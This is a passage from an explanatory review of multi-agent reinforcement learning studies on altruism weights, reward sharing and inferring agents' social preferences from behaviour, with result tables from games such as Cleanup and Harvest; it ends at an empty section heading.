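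To separate the effects of altruism and fairness, Wei and colleagues lowered s from 0.9 to 0.1 with ρ fixed at 0.6, which raises the altruism weight at equal rewards from 0.11 to 9. As s fell, the agents cleaned the river more and at first shared the work more evenly, but at the lowest values both the work and the rewards became very unequal. Strengthening the fairness motive by lowering ρ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided the work and the apples more evenly.

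In Harvest, the combined agents collected 720 apples per episode, compared with 580 for utilitarian, 490 for selfish and 430 for inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues used only one random seed for this comparison, so it is much weaker evidence than the Cleanup result. They also tested a range of selfishness coefficients only with pairs of agents. The one test with five agents varied fairness in Harvest, and even an extreme preference for equality didn't fully prevent overharvesting.

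### Estimating what others receive

All of these agents learn from other agents' rewards, which a simulation can provide directly. Outside a simulation, an agent can see what others do but not how much they gain from it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent estimates others' rewards from its own experience. For example, an agent that has learned it earns 1 point for eating an apple assumes that another agent it sees eating an apple also earns 1 point.

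The first test was Escape Room, a game in which at least three of five agents must lose 1 point each to pull a lever so that anyone at the door can leave and earn 10. The best total is 17. If two agents already pull the lever, a third who joins them loses 1 and gives two others 10 each, so a weight of 1/20 on each of those two agents' rewards is enough to offset the loss. Selfish agents never learned to escape. Altruistic agents that saw the true rewards reached 17, and those that estimated them reached 15.7.

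The next table gives average results over eight runs in Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven. The selfish agents use PPO, another standard algorithm.

| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Altruistic, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
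| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Estimates of each other's rewards are clearly enough for cooperation in Cleanup, and in Harvest altruists using them earn roughly twice the selfish total. The negative figures come from agents that fined each other, and these figures varied enormously between runs. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy helped in Harvest, so its effect there seems to depend heavily on training details.

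In Cleanup, the group of altruists with the highest total reward split into agents that mostly cleaned and agents that mostly ate apples. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing in the whole run. The inequity-averse agents with estimates each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but their total reward was 12% lower. Someone who judges cooperation by joint welfare will prefer the altruists, even though one of them worked only for the others' benefit.

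The agents with estimates also differed in other ways from those with true rewards, so these results don't show that estimates are better. The altruists with estimates shared more evenly because Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates to weight each policy update. When they added the same kind of estimates to the reward instead, the total was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimates also had a prediction of how much each agent was about to earn. This stopped them from treating a cleaner as poor just before its apples grew, and it doubled their total. Without it, they would have produced less than the agents with true rewards.

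The method also requires each agent to receive everyone else's observations and actions during training, and its estimates of their rewards are accurate only if everyone gets the same reward for the same event. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the agents still cooperated, but they didn't learn to leave more apples for those who valued them more, whether they were trained on true or estimated rewards.

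Mohamed and colleagues ran a control in Harvest with agents that rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else's. These agents collected 302 points, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents, and their poorest member did better than the poorest member of any other group. Rescaling doesn't change an agent's preferences, so some of the improvement that researchers attribute to altruism may come from the size of the rewards.

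### How a high weight interferes with learning

Including other agents' payoffs in an agent's reward makes that reward noisier. Suppose five agents' payoffs vary independently with equal variance. An agent that puts a weight of 1 on each of the others learns from a reward with five times the variance of its own payoff. It therefore needs about five times as many trials to measure the effect of an action that changes only its own payoff. Wei and colleagues report the same problem. Their combined agents learned more slowly than the baselines, although they ended up with more reward.

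A shared reward also makes it unclear which agent deserves credit. If one agent cleans the river while another wanders, both agents' training rewards rise, and the wanderer may learn to keep wandering. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, try to solve this by giving each agent two sets of predictions, one for its own payoff and one for its contribution to joint welfare. The agent chooses its actions according to a weighted mixture of the two. One version of their method estimates the contribution by comparing the agent's action with the others it could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

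The results suggest that assigning credit isn't always the main obstacle. In Harvest with five agents, selfish agents collected about 200 apples per episode, agents trained with the new method collected more than 800, and agents trained on a simple mixture of rewards did even better.

Some agents trained on each other's rewards stop pursuing their own task because doing so maximizes the reward they were trained on. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because this lowers the average arrival time. They also modify a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10. One player can instead choose "sacrifice", which gives the other player 21 and itself nothing. A player with an altruism weight above 10/11 prefers sacrifice to mutual cooperation, since it gives up 10 so that the other gains 11. In their experiment,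 which raised the weight in steps of 0.1, learning agents began to sacrifice at 0.9.

A lower weight can even improve the total. In Eldorado, a survival game, two agents need food and water and can steal from each other by attacking. Selfish agents survived for about 800 of 1,000 steps. With a weight of 1, agents trained with one version of the new method survived longer than this on average, but a single agent took all the resources. With a weight of 0.5, both agents survived. In Harvest, by contrast, the total kept rising with the weight, while the apples became less evenly divided.

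In Eldorado, each agent also had a perverse incentive to die before its partner, even though both were supposed to care about each other's survival. An agent that dies gets −1 and its episode ends, so its partner's later death doesn't lower its utility. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, and the agents die after 100 and 200 steps. With an altruism weight of 1, the agent that dies first has a discounted utility of −0.37, while the agent that dies second has −0.50 because it counts both deaths.

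Agents trained on a simple mixture of rewards did have this problem, and survived less well than selfish ones. Ivanov and colleagues avoid it by combining the agents' predicted future payoffs instead of the rewards they receive at each step, so a partner's later death counts even if the agent dies first.

### Gifts between selfish agents

Agents can also share rewards without anyone changing their objectives. In 2020, Lupu and Precup proposed gifting, which adds an action that lets an agent give some of its own reward to another. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) applied gifting to Stag Hunts with the same payoffs as before, except that hunting alone yielded −2, −6 or −10.

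In a game played once, a selfish agent always does better by keeping its reward, so no agent gives anything in equilibrium. Wang and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria are therefore the same as without gifts. But when they analyzed the game with a penalty of −6 and gifts of 10, both agents ended up hunting from more starting points than without gifts. The agents gave gifts early in training and then stopped.

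Wang and colleagues explain the larger basin by saying that gifts make hunting less risky, but their equations don't quite support that. Both agents choose at the same time, so a gift arrives whether its recipient hunts or forages, and it cancels out when the recipient compares the two. The larger basin must come from how the extra actions alter the giver's learning.

They present gifting as less demanding than prosocial shaping because shaping requires someone to force agents to be altruistic. This is true if the aim is to change every agent, but Peysakhovich and Lerer's designer changes only their own. That designer does need to know the partner's rewards, which gifting doesn't require.

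Gifting can't replace an altruism weight in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. The reward-sharing contracts described earlier solve that problem because they are binding. Gifts could be more effective in repeated games, because an agent can learn to cooperate only with partners who give it gifts.

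## What happens when agents have different weights, or learn them?

In most of the training experiments so far, researchers gave every prosocial agent the same altruism weight, chosen in advance. Real groups contain people with different weights, and a designer may not know which weight a game requires. Other researchers have therefore trained agents with a range of weights, or let the weights change during training.

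### Two ways to turn an angle into a reward

Work on mixed groups usually gives each agent an SVO angle, but the same angle can mean two different things. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a target for how rewards should be split. The actual split also has an angle, arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and the agent pays a penalty for missing its target:

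utility = own reward − v × |target angle − actual angle|.

Here v sets the size of the penalty. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a direct projection, which later work also uses:

utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward.

Suppose an agent with a target angle of 45° gets 3 points and the other four agents in its group get 0, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1. The actual angle is arctan(1/3), or 18.4°, which is 26.6° (0.46 radians) below the target. With v = 0.2 and angles in radians, the penalty is 0.09 and the utility is 2.91. The projection gives 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1, or 2.83.

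These two numbers are close, but the formulas respond very differently when the rewards change.

| Own reward | Others' average | Utility with a target of 45° | Utility with projection at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.91 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.89 | 7.78 |

With the penalty, a 45° agent wants equality, and it is worse off when the others get 9 than when they get 3. At 0°, its target is for the others to get nothing, so it is slightly hostile rather than selfish. The penalty also depends only on the ratio of the rewards. As long as nobody's reward is negative, a better split at any one step can't be worth more than 0.16 to the agent in this example, however much the others gain. (McKee, Gemp and colleagues calculate the angle from rewards smoothed over time, so small penalties can add up.)

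Only the projection corresponds to a fixed altruism weight, which is tan θ on the others' average. In a group of five, a weight of 1 on each of the other four agents is a weight of 4 on their average, so θ is about 76°.

### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues used the penalty formula to train populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once someone eats its last apple. In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with all agents sharing an angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with average angles from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°.

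The table shows average results for some of these populations. An equality score of 1 means that all agents received the same reward.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
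| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent is at 90°, each wants the others to receive the rewards, which can't happen for all of them at once. Most agents worked for the group while a few specialised in eating the apples. Total reward was high, but it went to a small part of the population.

McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median rewards, which a few rich agents can't raise. The median was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, both in HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and in Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2).

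This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because no uniform population had an angle of 75°, the average that worked best among the mixed ones. At 45°, uniform and mixed populations had fairly similar totals. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but there was no statistically detectable pattern like this in Cleanup. Much of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from a better average angle.

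The angles affected behaviour. McKee and colleagues studied one successful mixed population in each game, each with an average angle of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution and more often went to clean while they could still see apples to eat.

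They also take a high median as a sign that agents learned policies that work in many groups. This evidence is indirect because the agents played only with members of their own population.

The researchers set these angles, and an agent that could choose its own would probably lower it. Agents with higher angles tended to get splits that favoured the others. The language-model players in Port of Mars showed the same pattern.

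### Do varied partners teach an agent to adapt?

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested agents with new partners. They used the projection formula to train agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in a stag hunt, a game of chicken and a prisoner's dilemma. In these versions, two players walk around collecting green (cooperative) and red (uncooperative) resources. When one player zaps the other, the mix each has collected determines its chance of cooperating, and both receive the expected payoff.

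In all three games, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of green resources, while four agents trained without an angle behaved alike. The pattern also held in a game where five players eat mushrooms. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Orange ones cost the eater 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms. High-angle agents ate more green and blue mushrooms, while low-angle agents ate red ones and sometimes orange ones.

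Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. In the stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken, it learned the reverse, which is also the selfish best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected.

The greed and fear thresholds explain the last result. The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents at 60° and 75° have altruism weights of 1.73 and 3.73, well above both thresholds. They cooperate whatever their partner does, so a selfish agent that trains with them has no reason to cooperate. Training with partners that have different fixed weights exposes it to a range of behavior, but doesn't teach it that partners may retaliate when it defects.

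The next table shows how selfish agents scored with unfamiliar partners, including some that play tit-for-tat. An agent would score 1 if it got the best result of any tested agent with every kind of partner.

| Game | Trained against varied angles | Trained against selfish agents | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
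| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best score only in the stag hunt, and by a small margin in an experiment with three training runs. Madhushani and colleagues also tried adding earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training, and selfish partners then gave better results than varied ones in all four games. They conclude that varied weights help when the problem is choosing between equilibria, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the stag hunt. Chicken also involves choosing between equilibria, and varied partners did worse there.

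### Can people tell the difference?

McKee, Bai and Fiske asked whether people notice an agent's weight and care about it. They trained agents to play Coins at 0° and 45°, which are altruism weights of 0 and 1 in a two-player game. They also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones. In three studies, 501 people played one-minute rounds with these agents for money.

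In the first study, participants rated the 45° agents warmer than the 0° agents (2.5 compared with 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4). They rated the clumsy agents less competent. These ratings were better predictors of which agents participants preferred than the points they had earned with each agent.

After one round in the third study, people chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they kept the agent, while perceived competence made no clear difference. In the first two studies, people preferred less competent agents when warmth was equal. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful selfish one, perhaps because the skilful one was better at taking their coins.

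Some participants admitted exploiting the 45° agents by taking coins from them, even though the agents were liked. Several said they felt guilty about it. Still, if people can refuse to deal with agents they find cold, even a designer who cares only about their own agent has some reason to give it a positive weight. The studies tested only two angles, so they don't show how high that weight should be.

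### Letting agents share out their rewards

A weight can also change during training. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, had a "team spirit" setting that its developers raised by hand. At first, each agent was trained on a mix of 76% its own reward and 6% each teammate's, an altruism weight of about 0.08. By the end, all five agents' rewards counted equally.

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets the agents make this adjustment themselves. Each agent decides how to divide its reward among all the agents, including itself, and the shares must add up to one. It then learns from what it keeps plus what the others give it.

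Suppose Ann keeps 80% of her reward and Ben gives her 40% of his. Ann maximises 0.8 × her own reward + 0.4 × Ben's reward, so her altruism weight on Ben is 0.5. In Coins, this is the weight at which taking his coins stops being worthwhile. Ann can change her weight by changing how much she keeps, but it is positive only if Ben gives her some of his reward.

The agents adjust their shares to reduce the price of anarchy. Calculating it for a whole game is usually impossible, so Gemp and colleagues consider only the small region between the agents' current strategies and their next learning step. There, they show that the price of anarchy is roughly at most

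1 + step size × max(0, fastest rate at which any agent's loss is growing).

A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, counted here after sharing, and the growth rate is proportional. If one agent's loss grows by 2% in a step, the limit is 1.02, and if nobody's loss is growing, it is 1, the lowest possible value. This suggests a simple rule for each agent:

1. Start by keeping 99% of the reward.
2. Make a small random change to the shares and train with it for a while.
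3. If the shared-out reward falls, move the shares in the opposite direction.
4. Otherwise leave them alone, and then try another change.

(In Coins and Cleanup, a large constant in the rule makes the agent adjust its shares after almost every trial, but by more when its reward has fallen.)

The method worked well in several games. In a traffic network where adding a shortcut lengthens four selfish drivers' trips from 65 to 80 minutes, the agents came close to the lowest possible total travel time. In Coins, they earned nearly as much in total as agents trained on joint reward, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while. In Cleanup, they earned more than selfish agents and took turns cleaning, whereas agents trained to maximise the total always split into two cleaners and three eaters.

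An agent can also learn different weights for different agents. In a simulated election with two candidates in each of two parties, each candidate learned a weight of about 1 for their party colleague and less than 0.1 for each rival.

The rule makes only small adjustments, so it can miss better outcomes that are further away. Gemp and colleagues describe a game in which two agents that already share everything equally still settle on the second-best outcome from three sevenths of random starting points.

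### Would a selfish agent agree to share?

The signal in D3C is an agent's reward after sharing, but a selfish agent wants to maximise its original reward. Gemp and colleagues also tried using that as the signal. This worked in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can benefit from giving away part of its reward because its partner then cares how well the agent does. But using the original reward failed to bring the price of anarchy down to one with three, five or ten players.

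In Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others, each agent learns which rewards to give others by maximising its own original, selfish reward minus a penalty for giving, as Gemp and colleagues describe it. But the agent needs access to every other agent's policy, which a real competitor would be unlikely to reveal.

Some agents might refuse to share at all. Gemp and colleagues prove that, in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, D3C agents end up with lower losses than agents that always defect. With three players, for example, two D3C agents lose 1.5 each and a lone defector loses 2.5. This result depends on players being able to decide separately how to treat each of the others, which is unusual. The D3C agents can cooperate with each other and defect against the free rider, and their cooperation with each other also directly adds to the free rider's loss. In Cleanup,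 by contrast, an agent can't clean the river for some agents and not for others.

### Random weights that lead to reciprocity

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) randomizes the weights instead of choosing them or letting agents learn them. At the start of every episode, the training program divides the agents into random groups and draws weights within each group. Each agent receives these weights with random noise added, along with the level of that noise. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, with all weights on others set to zero and no noise.

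The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so an agent needs an altruism weight of at least 1/2 to cooperate. Under Baker's sampling rule, an agent's weight is above 1/2 in three eighths of training episodes. An agent that can't tell whether its weight is above 1/2 in the current episode can learn to cooperate when its partner does, because a partner who knows more may be cooperating for a good reason, which makes its behaviour useful evidence.

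In the original game, agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Uncertainty made this reciprocity more stable. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in the same group shared rewards almost equally and knew it, presumably because they had no need to watch their partners.

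Although the tested agents care only about their own payoff, they have a reason to keep cooperating. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9, so there are nine more rounds on average. If an agent defects and its partner then defects permanently, the agent gains 2 immediately but loses about 18 later. A selfish learner could therefore keep cooperating with partners who reciprocate, though it would do better to exploit anyone who always cooperates.

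Baker also looked for reputations by having three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. The agents learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others. In a harder test, they favoured a partner they had cooperated with over a known defector. They did this far from perfectly, and only if they had often trained against older versions of their opponents. Baker later found informally that allowing negative weights made reputations emerge much more reliably.

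The same training produced teams in Prisoner's Buddy, a game in which each of five players can choose another player or sit out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each, but a player whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the player they chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode, even though leaving a partner for someone new can be tempting.

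In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, Baker's agents earned more and died less often than selfish ones. A single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths because the other two teamed up to keep it away from the food. Baker's agents still did worse than agents trained in fixed teams, and learning took millions of episodes.

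## Can an altruism weight be recovered from observed behaviour?

One act of cooperation reveals little about an agent's altruism weight. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects cooperation with probability q cooperates if their weight is above (1 + q)/(4 − q). Suppose Ann cooperates. She may have a weight of 0.3 and see only a 10% chance that the other player will cooperate, which puts the cutoff at 0.28. Or she may have a weight of 0.6 and see an 80% chance, which puts it at 0.56.

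An observer who doesn't know what Ann expects can conclude only that her altruism weight is at least 1/4 if she cooperates, or at most 2/3 if she defects. Someone with a weight between these values might do either.

Watching more people doesn't solve the problem, because the weights we infer still depend on what we assume people expected. In the experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini described earlier, 51% of people cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 5. If they all expected that rate, about half of them had a weight above 0.34. That threshold falls to 0.25 if they all expected 20% cooperation, and rises to 0.46 if they all expected 90%.

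### Other reasons to cooperate

Expectations are only one of the things that an observer can mistake for altruism.

Two selfish players can sustain cooperation in the same game if they meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds. An observer who analysed one round as a separate game would wrongly infer that both have an altruism weight of at least 1/4. A player who cooperates to gain a good reputation with onlookers would also appear altruistic.

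A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. A fixed altruism weight would have to be below −1/4 to explain this, but the same person may be generous to someone who hasn't insulted them. In *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007) estimated reciprocity separately from preferences over payoffs for a representative sample of Dutch responders, partly by using their beliefs about how likely each offer was. The relative importance of the two motives varied with people's social and economic background, so an observer can't apply the same correction for reciprocity to everyone.

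How often someone makes one particular choice can't show whether they are altruistic or just erratic. Suppose someone can pay $1 to give a stranger $3, and the odds that they do are exp(u/τ) to 1, where u is their gain in utility from paying and τ measures how erratic their choices are. A selfish person with τ = 1 pays 27% of the time, and so does a less erratic person with an altruism weight of 0.2 and τ = 0.4.

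An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup may care about the others' apples, or it may like cleaning. Researchers who wrote the reward function know which, but someone who sees only the behaviour does not, because they don't know the agent's own payoffs.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, mutual defection is an equilibrium at any altruism weight up to 1, even at weights where mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. An observer who sees both players defect therefore learns almost nothing about their weights.

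The last problem also arises in economists' studies of firms. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) describes two firms that each decide whether to enter a market, where each would earn less if the other entered too. The observer's estimate of how much less depends on what the firms do when either could profitably enter alone. In a pure Nash equilibrium exactly one enters, but very cautious firms might both stay out.

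Suppose the firms' costs are independent and normally distributed, and 13% of markets have no firm. The loss from competition is then 0.36 standard deviations of cost if the firms play a Nash equilibrium, and either 0.52 or 0.84 if they are cautious. A subsidy for firms that enter alone always reduces the number of unserved markets under the Nash assumption, but can increase it if firms are cautious. Kashaev and Salcedo prove that an observer can tell such assumptions apart if circumstances that affect only one firm's profits vary enough.

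### From a range to an estimate

Several of these problems disappear when the other person is passive, as in the SVO questionnaires, because Ann has no response to predict and nothing to repay. If she gives up $2 so that a stranger gets $10, but refuses to give up $4 for the same gain, her weight is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Each further question can halve the range. Five well-chosen questions would narrow a weight between 0 and 1 to an interval about 0.03 wide, provided that Ann has a single weight and never makes a mistake. If she made a mistake early on, all the later questions would cover the wrong part of the scale.

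Varying the payoffs also helps separate altruism from error. In the $1-for-$3 example, the selfish person and the steadier altruist both paid 27% of the time. If the stranger's gain rises to $6, the selfish person still pays 27% of the time, but the altruist pays 62%.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, developed a method for inferring a person's weights from choices with varied payoffs. The method starts with a spread of possible weights and a fixed assumption about how erratic the person is. After each choice, weights that made the choice likely gain probability and the others lose it. They tested the method on 945 simulated pairs, in which one program chose between random allocations and another estimated its altruism. After 24 choices, the correlation between true and inferred altruism was 0.89. Averaged over the last three rounds, the correlation was between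 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic.

Agents with very different altruism weights can look alike if the test situations are badly chosen. In one experiment, people watched computer agents choose in eight situations. An agent with an altruism weight of 1 and a completely selfish agent made the same choice in six of them.

In the main experiment, 73 students chose between allocations in which every payoff was a whole number from 1 to 5. Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 formulas to these choices and estimated that people typically valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. That would be an altruism weight of roughly 0.11, although the best formula also included aversion to inequality and raised the payoffs to different powers.

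This figure depends heavily on the model of error. With payoffs from 1 to 5, the most efficient sacrifice is to give up 1 so that the other person gains 4. An agent with a single weight who never made mistakes would therefore make the same choices at every weight between 0 and 1/4. Only the pattern of mistakes can distinguish a weight of 0.11 from 0.02 or 0.2. The students also had eight seconds per choice and received course credit.

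### Asking people what they expect

When the other person has a choice, researchers can ask players what they expect that person to do. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) did this in an ultimatum game over €10 with a representative Dutch sample. Proposers could offer €4.50 or €5.50 but not exactly half.

A selfish proposer dividing €10 might make a generous-looking offer of €4.50 to avoid a rejection, which would leave them with nothing. If they think that 90% of people would accept €4.50 and only half would accept €3, they expect to keep €4.95 on average by offering €4.50 and €3.50 by offering €3.

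Bellemare and colleagues asked 377 proposers, after they had made their offers, how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The average answers differed substantially from the true acceptance rates. The researchers then estimated people's aversion to inequality twice, once using the stated expectations and once assuming that everyone knew the true rates.

A separate dictator game, whose results hadn't been used in the estimation, provided a test. The version that assumed accurate expectations predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and that almost nobody would give €4.50, although that was the most common gift. The version with stated expectations predicted the distribution quite well.

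The fitted model also predicts different motives for similar offers. In its predictions, young, highly educated men without jobs mostly made fair offers because they expected people to refuse low ones, while older, less educated men mostly made them because they disliked unequal outcomes. An observer who looked only at the offers could miss this difference.

Stated expectations should be interpreted with care because they can depend on how the question is worded. Proposers were more pessimistic when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it. More optimistic proposers also tended to be less bothered by receiving less than the other player, so Bellemare and colleagues had to estimate expectations and preferences together.

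Stanley and colleagues had their students make choices and predict one another's, and found a similar gap between preferences and expectations. The students disliked being ahead more than being behind, but they expected others to feel the opposite. A researcher who assumed that people expect others to be like themselves would have misjudged the students' expectations.

### Working backwards from behaviour

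Outside the laboratory, an observer usually can't choose which questions to put to an agent. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an agent's behaviour to search for a reward function under which that behaviour would be nearly optimal. Inverse game theory does the same for several agents at once, so it also needs an assumption about how they respond to each other.

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) tests how much that assumption matters. It simulates a game of chicken in which each player's utility is a weighted sum of two known features, with weights 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. The players follow a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light coordinates their actions and neither player gains by ignoring it.

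| Method's assumption | Average error, 500 observations | Average error, 1,000 | Average error, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium (fits a full distribution) | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Correlated equilibrium (older method) | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Each player makes a noisy reply to the other's last move | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for all four weights would have given an average error of 0.15. Using 500 observations of a single game hardly improved on that guess even with the right assumption, and using 1,000 observations with the wrong assumption gave a much worse answer.

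The same three researchers also simulated cars meeting at a junction without signals. When the drivers acted independently, the methods based on correlated equilibrium no longer fitted well, while the method based on noisy replies predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. The simulated drivers' utilities included urgency, delay and collision risk, but not concern for the other driver.

In an earlier study, *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimated drivers' concern for others by inferring their social value orientation (SVO) angles from the paths of their cars. They reported that this reduced errors in predicting those paths by 25%. Villin and Dimitrakakis mention a 2023 project that used a related inverse method to analyse human driving habits.

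An angle can improve predictions without measuring altruism. Suppose a driver lets another car merge, losing two seconds and saving the other driver six. If both value time equally, the first driver's altruism weight is at least 1/3. But if the first driver is in no hurry and values each second half as much as the other driver does, a weight of 1/6 is enough. A driver who expects the other car to push in anyway may yield only to avoid a crash. In all three cases, a high angle correctly predicts that the driver will yield in similar traffic, but it may not predict what the same driver would do when late for work.

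### Watching an agent with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis address the problem of unknown payoffs by observing each agent in more than one group. Their agents put a weight of λ on the average of the others' payoffs. The observer knows how actions change the state of the environment but not the payoffs or the values of λ.

They make four main assumptions:

1. Each agent's payoff depends only on the state and its own action, so agents affect each other by changing the state.
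2. Agents know one another's payoffs.
3. An agent has the same λ towards everybody.
4. Play is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium. Each agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), given how the others behave, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

An observer who has recordings of only one group can't determine the payoffs, even knowing every altruism weight λ, because adding potential-based shaping rewards to the payoffs doesn't change how well they fit the recordings.

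A second group helps when λ is also unknown. Suppose, for example, that Ann can steer events towards state X or Y. Ben gets 1 in X and 0 in Y, while Cara gets 0 in X and 1 in Y. Let a be how much more Ann herself enjoys X than Y. Her total preference for X is a + λ when she plays with Ben and a − λ when she plays with Cara.

If Ann's behaviour with Ben implies a preference of 0.7 for X, she might be selfish and like X (a = 0.7, λ = 0), or be indifferent to X herself and want to help Ben (a = 0, λ = 0.7). If her behaviour with Cara implies a preference of −0.1, only a = 0.3 and λ = 0.4 fit both preferences.

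In this example the observer already knows what Ben and Cara want, but Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem doesn't require this knowledge. It covers n + 1 agents who play in groups of n, with each agent observed in two groups. If the two groups differ enough, the agents' behaviour determines every λ exactly and every agent's payoffs up to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough for everyone to appear twice.

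"Differ enough" is a condition on the rank of a matrix. For each action that Ann can take, let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from any state to any other when Ben is her partner, and T′ the same matrix when Cara is. Put I − γT and I − γT′ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor, and stack the results for all of Ann's actions. The stacked matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, the highest possible, where |S| is the number of states. Any change to Ann's payoffs that depends on her actions would then be detectable in at least one group. If Cara behaved exactly as Ben does, watching Ann with her would add no information, and the condition would fail in any game with more than one state.

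The proof also requires the others' average payoffs to differ between states, which the rank condition doesn't guarantee. If Ben and Cara received the same amount whatever happened, λ would never affect Ann's behaviour, so nobody could recover it.

The same rewards can produce more than one quantal response equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say that this equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, is unique for given rewards. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, two players with a weight of 0.6 and β = 5 have three such equilibria, in which each cooperates about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. The theorem still holds because it works backwards from whichever equilibrium the observer sees, but a method that has to calculate the equilibrium from the rewards could pick the wrong one.

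The assumption that λ is the same towards everyone matters more. If Ann can care about Ben and Cara to different degrees, the example has three unknowns and only two equations. Her weights could be 0.2 on Ben and 0.6 on Cara, with a = 0.5, or 0.6 on Ben and 0.2 on Cara, with a = 0.1. The observer couldn't tell which of them she cares about more. Edgeworth expected weights to vary from person to person, and Levine's conditional weights also vary.

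### How well the method works

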